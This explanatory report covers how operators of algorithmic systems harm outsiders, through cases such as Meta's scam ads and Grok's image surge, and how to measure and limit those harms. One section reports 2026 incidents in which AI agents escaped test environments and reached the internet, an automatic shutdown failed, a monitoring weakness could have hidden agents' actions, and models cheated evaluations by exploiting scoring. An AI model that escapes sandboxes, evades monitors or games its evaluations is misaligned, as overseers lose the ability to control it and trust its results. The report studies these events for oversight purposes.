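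A company can also lose track of what its own system affects. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues that draws on their work at Google, attributes this partly to "undeclared consumers", which are other systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. For example, a shop might build a model to predict which parcels customers will return, and save the predictions in a log. Another team finds the log and uses it to decide who waits longest on the customer service line. When the first team updates its model, some customers wait longer, but the team's tests don't detect this because they cover only returned parcels.

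Two systems can also influence each other through the outside world, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop. For instance, a bug in one investment company's trading model could change what a rival's model buys. They warn that feedback loops of any kind are harder to detect when they work gradually, and that small-scale results rarely match what happens at full scale.

These connections make a flaw hard to remove even after someone finds it. If other models have learned to correct for the flaw, fixing it makes the whole system worse until engineers have rebuilt those models too. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". Their paper reports engineers' experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Most of the problems it describes affect the company itself, but a company that struggles to notice those is even less likely to notice harm to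 outsiders.

### Counting active seconds

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns X and makes the chatbot Grok, is a recent example of an organisation favouring the short term. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pushed to make Grok more popular after he left his government role in May 2025. It says he repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures in fine detail how long people spend with the product. According to The Independent, the story relies on at least seven unnamed former employees and some leaked documents.

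In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs those people had posted of themselves. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a longtime critic of Musk, estimated more than 3 million in 11 days. These figures come to roughly 160,000 and 270,000 images a day, so the exact scale is uncertain.

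On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. The New York Times (2026) noted that he didn't mention the images. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the surge came from them, or whether the new metric influenced any decision about what Grok would draw. But a company that judged those four days by engagement would have called them a great success, because engagement counts the people in the photographs only as users.

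### What Meta knew about scam advertisements

It is easier to tell whether an organisation caused harm by mistake or tolerated it when its internal records become public. In late 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about advertisements that defraud users, in stories reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Users count as outsiders here because they have no say in how Meta selects ads.

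Meta's early handling of scams looks like an error. In 2022 it classed scam ads as "low severity" because staff saw them as a bad "user experience", even though victims could lose their savings. Its written rules were also too narrow. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The others, such as promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rules were only a proxy for fraud, and a team that enforced them perfectly would have let about 112 of the 146 through.

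By late 2024, Meta's staff had measured the problem, so error no longer explained much. They projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads alone. In May 2025, safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

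Meta's ad optimisation added to the harm. The system chooses ads to match each user's interests, so people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more scam ads. Clicks on scams pick out the people who are easiest to defraud, though clicks may be a fair sign of interest in products such as shoes.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If those ratings are accurate, a group of 100 advertisers rated at 94% contains 94 fraudsters and six honest businesses, and Meta bans none of them. If Meta could only ban or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

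Meta charged likely fraudsters more to win the auctions that decide which ads appear. This reduced the number of scam ads but earned Meta more from each one that remained. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to reduce scams, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

The clearest evidence that Meta tolerated the harm is the limit it set on enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen beyond a set limit. A company can use one to protect people while it pursues revenue, but Meta used this one to limit the revenue it lost by acting against fraud. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every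 six months from the scam ads with "higher legal risk". Even if the team had blocked only those ads, the limit would have let it remove only about 4% of them by revenue.

Staff also expected fines of up to $1 billion and concluded that this income of $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Court decisions, including a German ruling on scam advertisements, could change that comparison. According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

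Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have done more. Chinese companies can't advertise to Chinese users on Facebook, but they spent over $18 billion in 2024 to reach people elsewhere, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this paid for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Staff then paused the team's work after "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), according to a document, and Meta disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

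Stone called the documents a selective view of Meta's approach, and said the 10% projection was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. A Meta representative later told The Media Leader that real scams might have made up 3% to 4% of 2024 revenue, which the outlet put at $5 billion to $7 billion. That is less than half the original projection but at least five times the fines staff expected.

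In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. This total can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because one ad can appear on millions of screens. Meta (2026) also promises that advertisers whose identity it has verified will bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

### Whose objective was it?

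When several organisations share a system, each can say that someone else chose the objective. With the hospital score, the manufacturer could say it had promised to predict cost and did so accurately. The hospital could say it had bought a standard product, and the doctors could say they had only acted on the hospital's list. Each claim would be partly true, and nobody would have had the job of asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

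Suppose a flawed score does 150 units of harm to patients, and the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctors could each correct it at a cost of 90. If each expects to bear a third of the blame, each would have to spend 90 to avoid a loss of 50, so none of them acts, although a correction would save 60 overall. In reality, each may expect a far smaller share.

Optimisation makes it easier to pass responsibility along. Laufer and colleagues argue that choosing an objective is always a value judgement, but that writing a decision as a variable in a formula "avoids thorny questions" about who is in control and whether they ought to be. A model might represent a regulatory fine as a single number, leaving out the officials and procedures that produce it. In machine learning, people sometimes choose an objective simply because it is easy to compute, rather than for its effects on anyone.

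In China, a chain of intermediaries made it even harder to say who was responsible for a fraudulent ad. According to the stories on the Pulitzer Prizes page, Meta sold most of its ads there through 11 agencies. These agencies shared their accounts with smaller ones, whose clients Meta often couldn't identify. When software flagged an ad from one of the top agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen.

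In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had brought in $28 million in a month from ads that broke the rules, and that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

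Meta designed the chain of agencies that hid the fraudsters from it, and paid the agencies a commission of about 10%. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta had hired, concluded that the company's "own behavior and policies" were promoting corruption in the Chinese ad market, according to Fortune (2025).

In a similar dispute, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, is suing Meta in an American court over ads that used his likeness to promote bogus cryptocurrency investments. The Straits Times' *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* reports that Meta claims protection under a law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, while Forrest's lawyers say that Meta's AI tools reshaped the ads.

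The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz saw such tools at work when he placed test ads advertising a return of 10% a week. Meta's software suggested ten variations and offered to direct his money to whichever performed best. One variation began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" His test doesn't show what happened to the ads with Forrest's face, but it weakens the claim that an advertiser alone decides what a scam ad looks like.

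### How good are the operators' reasons?

Operators have their own reasons to limit harm. Rob Leathern, a former Facebook director, told Fortune that lost trust makes advertising less effective for every advertiser and puts the business at risk. This pressure works best when the victims are valuable to the company and can see what happened. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these might upset advertisers and public figures. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT within days, after users noticed the flattery. The pressure is much weaker when the victims are scattered users who each lose money once, or residents who never had the app and so can't respond by deleting it.

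Harm to outsiders is also hard to measure, which is a fair excuse for some systems. A navigation company doesn't receive any data from a woman waiting to leave her driveway, although it is certainly wrong to give her time no weight. Meta doesn't have this excuse, because its staff had estimated how many scam ads people saw and how much money the ads brought in.

Some of the measures Meta cites are hard to interpret. Stone said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half. Reports fall when there are fewer scams, but also when people give up reporting, and in 2023 Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

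Regulators' measurements were easy to influence. Officials in Japan judged Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, until the searches turned up none for four days. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that staff had also removed the ads from the platforms, so people did see fewer scams. That is true of the ads they deleted, but once Meta was optimising for those searches, the results no longer indicated how many scams remained, an example of Goodhart's law.

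Some proxies may be the best available. A hospital with complete spending records but patchy diagnoses may find that no other proxy works as well as spending. But that argument needs evidence that someone tried an alternative. When the manufacturer of the hospital score tried one, most of the measured bias disappeared, so the usual proxy, spending, was not the best one. Meta also had an alternative to relying on clicks alone, because it already estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster and used those estimates to set prices.

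The operators' best argument is that enforcement harms people too. A shop that Meta bans by mistake loses customers, and it had no say in the threshold. The revenue limit counted both scams and honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, so the manager had some reason to be cautious.

Checking who advertisers are involves less guesswork than predicting which ones will commit fraud. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and preferred to wait until the law required it. Where governments required verification, as in Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads fell by as much as 29%. But Meta's system then showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often to people in other countries, and staff noted that this would move the harm there. Comparing Taiwan with those countries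 would therefore overestimate the effect of verification, because part of the difference would come from the increase in scam ads in the other countries.

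## Which management practices limit the spread, and how good is the evidence?

Researchers have tested a few practices in randomised trials, but for most the evidence is a handful of cases, and much of it comes from the operators. A practice can also look successful to whoever measures it and still leave outsiders no better off. For example, when scam ads were blocked in Taiwan, Meta's system showed them to people elsewhere.

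### Before building

An operator should start by listing who could lose from the system without having any say in it. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest asking who is affected and how, then choosing the level at which to deal with each harm: the system's individual decisions, the rules and taxes around it, day-to-day monitoring, or long-term strategy. A navigation app could weigh the minutes residents lose each time it chooses a route, while whether to send through traffic down residential streets at all is a question of strategy. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators that make such lists do less harm. A list also isn't enough on its own, as New Jersey officials found when they approached the navigation companies.

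The evidence is much better for comparing the proxy with the real goal. The operator measures the real goal for a sample of people, then checks whether people with the same score also have the same result on that measure. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the hospital score, and changing what it predicted removed most of the measured bias. Because the sample can be small, the operator can afford a measure that would be too expensive to use on everyone, such as a full medical examination.

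This check fails when the only record of the real goal comes from the same flawed process as the proxy. The Dutch benefits model learned from claims that officials had marked as wrong. Comparing its scores with the officials' later verdicts could have made the model look accurate even if the officials suspected the wrong people.

Sometimes the best decision is not to use the system at all. Amsterdam's welfare department developed a model called Smart Check to pick out benefit applications for investigation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a council representing welfare recipients objected to the project. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so the developers reweighted the training data. The city abandoned the model after a live trial in 2023, in which it was instead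 biased against Dutch applicants and women and was no better than caseworkers at picking applications worth investigating.

Amsterdam compared the model with the caseworkers it was supposed to help, and the comparison gave the city a reason to stop the project. This is one case, and organisations rarely publicise the systems they drop, so it is hard to know how often such a trial ends a project.

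### Adding outsiders' costs to the objective

If the operator goes ahead, it can put outsiders' costs into the objective as a penalty. Leaving out any benefits to outsiders, the system chooses the decision x that minimises

f_own(x) + γ·Ê(x)

where, as before, f_own is the operator's own cost and γ is a weight. Ê is the estimated cost to outsiders. The alternative is a hard limit. The system then minimises f_own(x) alone, but may choose only decisions for which Ê(x) stays below a set level.

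Suppose the first car to take a residential street each morning saves its driver three minutes, and each further car saves a little less, until the 300th saves nothing. Residents lose almost no time to the first car and a little more to each further car, up to three minutes for the 300th. When the highway jams, the first car saves nine minutes and the 900th saves nothing. These made-up figures give the following traffic.

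| Rule | Cars on an ordinary morning | Cars when the highway jams |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 300 | 900 |
| Penalty that counts half the harm | 200 | 600 |
| Penalty that counts all the harm | 150 | 450 |
| Limit of 150 cars | 150 | 150 |

On an ordinary morning with no penalty, drivers save 450 minutes in total and residents lose 450, so the shortcut produces no net gain. With the full penalty, drivers save 337.5 minutes and residents lose 112.5, for a net gain of 225 minutes, the largest possible. If the operator underestimates the harm by half, the net gain is only 25 minutes smaller, but residents lose 200 minutes instead of 112.5.

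Whether the limit or the penalty is better on the jammed morning depends on how 450 cars affect the street. If residents' losses keep growing at the same steady rate, 450 is the right number and the limit wastes drivers' time. If traffic stops completely at 200 cars and an ambulance can't get through, the penalty is far too low, because the operator estimated it from mornings when that never happened.

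Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a general rule for choosing between a limit and a price when the cost of cutting back is uncertain. A limit is better if harm rises steeply with each extra unit, and a price is better if harm rises gently and the cost of cutting back rises steeply. Limits also suit irreversible harms. Outsiders can check limits more easily too, since a town can count the cars on a street without seeing a navigation app's formula.

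The operator usually sets γ and has a reason to set it low. In the example, the app's users lose 112.5 minutes every ordinary morning under the full penalty, and a rival app without the penalty can advertise faster trips. A regulator could set γ instead, by charging the operator for each minute that residents lose.

Nokhiz and colleagues propose raising the weight as harm becomes visible, in proportion to the harm that a little more of the activity would add. Under their rule, the weight keeps rising as long as one more car does any harm. Unless the people who control the size of the adjustments stop them, the rule would eventually empty the street, although the best number of cars is 150. A more common method raises the weight while harm exceeds an agreed limit and lowers it while harm is below the limit. The penalty then gradually enforces the limit, which somebody still has to choose.

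When the weight is applied also matters. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of building a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays when a missed case is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One penalises missed cases 99 times as heavily during training. The other trains the model with an ordinary objective that treats both mistakes alike, then adjusts its predictions by the ratio. The researchers judged both by a measure that gives missed cases 99 times the weight of false alarms.

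The model trained without the weights did better at every stage of training and in every run. The result was the same for a different type of model that sorted pictures in a standard image collection.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training rewards, learning to tell patients apart and choosing what to report about them. The weights are right for the second task but weaken the reward for the first. A model trained with them reports 99% for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 99.9% for a patient with a 90% chance. Those reports are almost identical, so the model's score improves little when it learns to distinguish the two patients. If the model is trained without the weights, a hospital can instead follow up every patient whose predicted chance is above 1%, the point at which a missed case and a false alarm have the same expected cost.

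For a navigation app, this would mean predicting travel times as accurately as possible and counting residents' losses when choosing between routes. Outsiders can still matter in training, though. The hospital score had learned to predict spending instead of illness, and adjusting its output would not have fixed that. The result also comes from two tasks, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training has improved results on benchmark datasets. An operator can try both weighted and unweighted training.

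### Testing for harm to other people

A guardrail metric, which limits how far a measure may worsen, can protect outsiders as well as revenue. In the earlier example, a new ranking system provoked each user into sending one more hostile reply a week, a rise of 10%. If the operator had decided beforehand to stop any launch that raised hostile replies sent by more than 2%, it would have stopped this one. A guardrail on hostile replies received would not have stopped it, just as the ordinary A/B test did not.

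The stop value has to account for uncertainty. Suppose another change appears to raise hostile replies by 1%, with a margin of error that runs from a 2% fall to a 4% rise. The true rise could be twice the 2% limit, so the operator should run a larger test before approving the launch, even though the measured rise isn't statistically significant. The change passes only when the top of the range is below 2%.

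*Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (2021) reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that about a fifth of those never launched. This is decent evidence that guardrails can stop a launch, but not that they protect outsiders, since a company can choose only metrics that matter to its own business. Meta, for example, used a guardrail to protect its revenue against losses from removing scams.

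A cluster trial measures spillovers that an ordinary test misses. The operator groups users who mostly interact with each other, then gives the new version to whole groups chosen at random. If 80% of replies stay inside a cluster, the other 20% spread evenly over the rest of the service, and half the clusters get the provoking ranking system, about 10% of replies still pass between users who have that system and users who don't.

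- A user in a treated cluster receives 0.8 extra hostile replies from inside the cluster. The rest of the service sends another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of it is treated. The total is 0.9.
- A user in an untreated cluster receives only the 0.1 from outside.
- The trial measures 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the true effect of launching to everyone is 1.

The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the share of replies that stay inside a cluster. In an ordinary test of individual users, that share is practically zero, which is why the test showed no effect.

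The operator can recover the true figure by dividing 0.8 by 80%, provided that 80% of the extra hostile replies stay inside the cluster. The share might be lower, because provoked users might pick fights with strangers more often than they usually talk to them. If only half of the extra hostile replies stayed inside the cluster, the trial would measure 0.5, and dividing by 80% would give about 0.63 instead of the true figure of 1.

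Cluster trials also need many more people, because members of a cluster resemble each other. The usual formula for the loss of precision is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With clusters of 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.01, the result is about 11, so a trial on a million users is about as precise as an ordinary test on 91,000. Larger clusters would keep more replies inside, but the trial would have fewer clusters.

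There is good evidence that cluster randomization detects spillovers. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, David Holtz and colleagues tested a change in Airbnb's fees with a cluster-randomized test and an ordinary one at the same time. They attributed at least about a fifth of the effect in the ordinary test to spillovers. Spillovers can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. Here, guests who avoided a listing with higher fees could book an unaffected one nearby, so the ordinary test made the fees look more damaging than they were.

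The same design could cover people who don't use the service, if someone measured the effects on them. A navigation company could switch off residential shortcuts for a month in a random half of 200 towns, while every town counted the cars on its side streets. The towns would have to be far enough apart that traffic leaving one didn't end up in another. I know of no company that has published such a trial.

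An operator can detect harms that build up slowly by keeping a small random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes long experiments at Google in which people who saw many ads gradually learned to ignore them, an effect that a short test would have missed. The findings helped persuade Google to halve the number of ads in mobile search.

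Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of ads since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues surveyed users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. An average like this can easily miss the few people who lost their savings to a scam ad.

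Holdouts, like ordinary tests, miss harm that reaches everyone, such as when political parties rewrite their posts to suit a ranking system. To detect that, an operator would have to hold out a whole country or language, and few would accept that sacrifice.

### Release, rollback and complaints

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then everyone, and checks for trouble at each step. The security company CrowdStrike didn't do this when it sent customers a faulty update in July 2024. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, stranding passengers who had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. A first stage of 1% would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards. The fault was an ordinary software error, but machine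 learning systems are released in much the same way.

Staged release works well for faults that appear immediately and less well for harm that depends on scale. In the example of 4,000 drivers, a company that checked only its own users after the first 1,000 would have expanded the release, because at that stage only the other drivers were losing time.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the update that made its model flatter users, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, although staff then had to repair many crashed machines by hand. Restoring the software does not always undo its effects. People who followed political activists because X's ranking had shown them the activists' posts kept following them after the ranking was switched off, and a police department that switches off a predictive system keeps the records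 the system helped to create.

An operator's own monitoring covers its users and its software but not outsiders such as the residents of Haywood Avenue, so they need a way to complain. Since 2014, when the European Union's highest court required it, people in Europe have been able to ask Google to remove certain search results about them, whether or not they use Google. Google has ruled on millions of web addresses and removed roughly half of them. Although Google itself makes the first decision on each request, the example shows that a complaint channel for non-users can work on a large scale. Such a channel achieves little if nobody acts on the complaints, as with James Campbell's reports about his driveway.

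### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI's response is a useful test of limits and monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and designed its network controls so that breaking into one service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

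OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expected staff to pause the work if an alert concerned a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a lot for a company short of computing power.

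In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, and had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. It says it didn't find a route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

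Training resumed on October 1 without internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The exercise also helped outsiders by exposing a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released a fix. But METR and a second safety group, Redwood Research, said an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they hadn't verified the repairs.

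Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Shelving a model is expensive, so it is better evidence that test results can change what a company does than a policy document is.

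UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, on how often models cheated on tasks by exploiting the scoring. The later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, or about eight times in a thousand attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was also among the best, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Without comparable figures from before July, nobody can credit the difference to the new safeguards.

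Outsiders can protect themselves from an incident only if they learn of it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If the allegation is true, voluntary reporting seriously understated the number of incidents to the public.

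### Outside evaluators

In September both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access employees have, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine.

Outside readers may still not get to see the evidence behind an assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR began before this arrangement, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on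 them.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. The concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust both organisations' accounts.

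OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

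Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the assessors' staff and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its account, but other observers noticed the same gap in access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

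Pollution auditing provides strong evidence that these terms matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in which some factories had auditors assigned at random. A common fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories then cut their pollution. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company still chooses who examines it.

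The evaluations also cover fewer harms than the earlier sections describe. Most of the work examines whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't. An agent could pass these evaluations even if it harassed customers because its operator told it to reduce cancellations.

### Outsiders in the management standards

Operators can choose from several ready-made procedures, including the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups an organisation's tasks under four headings, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Mapping includes describing the system's likely effects on individuals, communities and society. Measuring includes giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results. Managing includes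 deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework covers most of the practices above, but it sets no limits on harm, and nobody checks whether organisations that claim to use it have done so.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should run its AI work, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The organisation must have a process for assessing the consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and society. An annex lists controls, including a way for outsiders to report adverse effects, but an organisation may leave out a control if it gives a justification. Certification covers the management process, so a navigation company could assess the effect on Haywood Avenue, record it, decide to accept it and still be certified.

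Banks have the oldest procedures of this kind. American regulators issued guidance on the risks of models in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its advice is good for any operator. It recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models, validate them before first use, monitor them afterwards and check products they buy from vendors. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get something changed.

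But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences in general. Its examples are losses and bad decisions at the bank, not harm to people outside it. Banks must still obey fair-lending and consumer laws. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's predictions with what happened, but that would not have exposed the problem with the hospital score either, because the score predicted spending accurately.

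The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple arithmetic, so Robodebt's averaging wouldn't have counted as a model. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance. The OCC, another of the agencies that issued it, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

I found no study of whether any of these documents reduces harm to outsiders. The closest evidence concerns ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) found that certified American factories cut their pollution faster than comparable uncertified ones. Factories choose whether to get certified, so the certified ones may have been better run and improving anyway.

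### The practices ranked by evidence

The practices below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they find or reduce harm, not by how useful they might be.

| Practice | Strength of evidence | What supports it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the proxy with the real goal | Strong | Hospital score, repeated on 3.7 million patients | The record of the real goal has the same bias |
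| Auditors the operator doesn't choose or pay | Strong for pollution, untested for AI | Randomised trial in Gujarat | The operator controls access or publication |
| Cluster trials | Strong for finding spillovers | Side-by-side trial at Airbnb | Harm leaves the cluster, or nobody measures non-users |
| Long-run holdouts | Moderate, for users only | Experiments at Google and Facebook | The harm reaches the holdout too |
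| Weights and limits in the objective | Moderate | Theory, and Facebook's removal of the weight on angry faces | The operator sets the weight too low |
| Applying error costs after training | Moderate | Two prediction tasks in Autor and colleagues | The model predicts the wrong thing |
| Staged release and rollback | Limited | Individual cases such as CrowdStrike | Harm appears only at scale or outlasts the system |
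| Monitoring and limits on access | Limited | OpenAI's 2026 incidents, with mixed results | Shutdown fails, or agents find a way round |
| Guardrail metrics | Limited | Airbnb's count of stopped launches | They protect the operator's own interests |
| Deciding not to build | Limited | Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model | Nobody compares the system with the alternative |
| Complaint channels and incident reports | Weak | Google's removal requests; OpenAI's notices to affected organisations | Nobody acts on complaints, or reports are incomplete |
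| Listing outsiders and following a management standard | Weak | Observational study of ISO 14001 | The operator records the harm and accepts it |

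## How do courts and regulators make operators pay for the harm?

A navigation company that stopped its app from sending drivers down Haywood Avenue would lose drivers to any rival that didn't. Operators can also abandon this kind of voluntary restraint whenever they like. Taxes, lawsuits and regulation don't depend on an operator's goodwill. In 2026, American courts ordered or approved payments by Meta that could reach tens of billions of dollars. Meta is contesting much of that amount, and very little of it depends on how much harm the company does from now on.

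### What each remedy needs to know

A tax puts a price on each unit of harm. In the earlier example of the residential shortcut, the best number of cars on an ordinary morning was 150, at which point one more car takes 1.5 minutes from residents. A toll that drivers value at 1.5 minutes would reduce traffic to that number. When the highway jams, the best number rises to 450, but the same toll would let through 750 cars. The government therefore has to know how much harm an extra car does and adjust the toll as conditions change, but it doesn't have to know who lives on the street or which app sent the driver.

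Nothing about a ranking system is as easy to count as cars. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024) proposes a 50% tax on large companies' revenue from digital advertising. Revenue is easy to measure but is only a proxy for harm, since a company would pay the same tax on an advertisement for shoes as on an equally expensive one for a fake investment.

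Liability makes the operator compensate people after the harm. A court needs to know only the losses of the people who sue, but those people have to prove that the operator caused their losses, and most victims never try. Suppose a system costs 1,000 people $2,000 each, and 50 of them sue and win. The operator pays $100,000 for $2 million of harm, as if its objective gave outsiders a weight of 0.05. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) sets out the standard correction, which is to divide the award by the chance that the operator has to pay. Here that chance is 5%, so the award is multiplied by 20.

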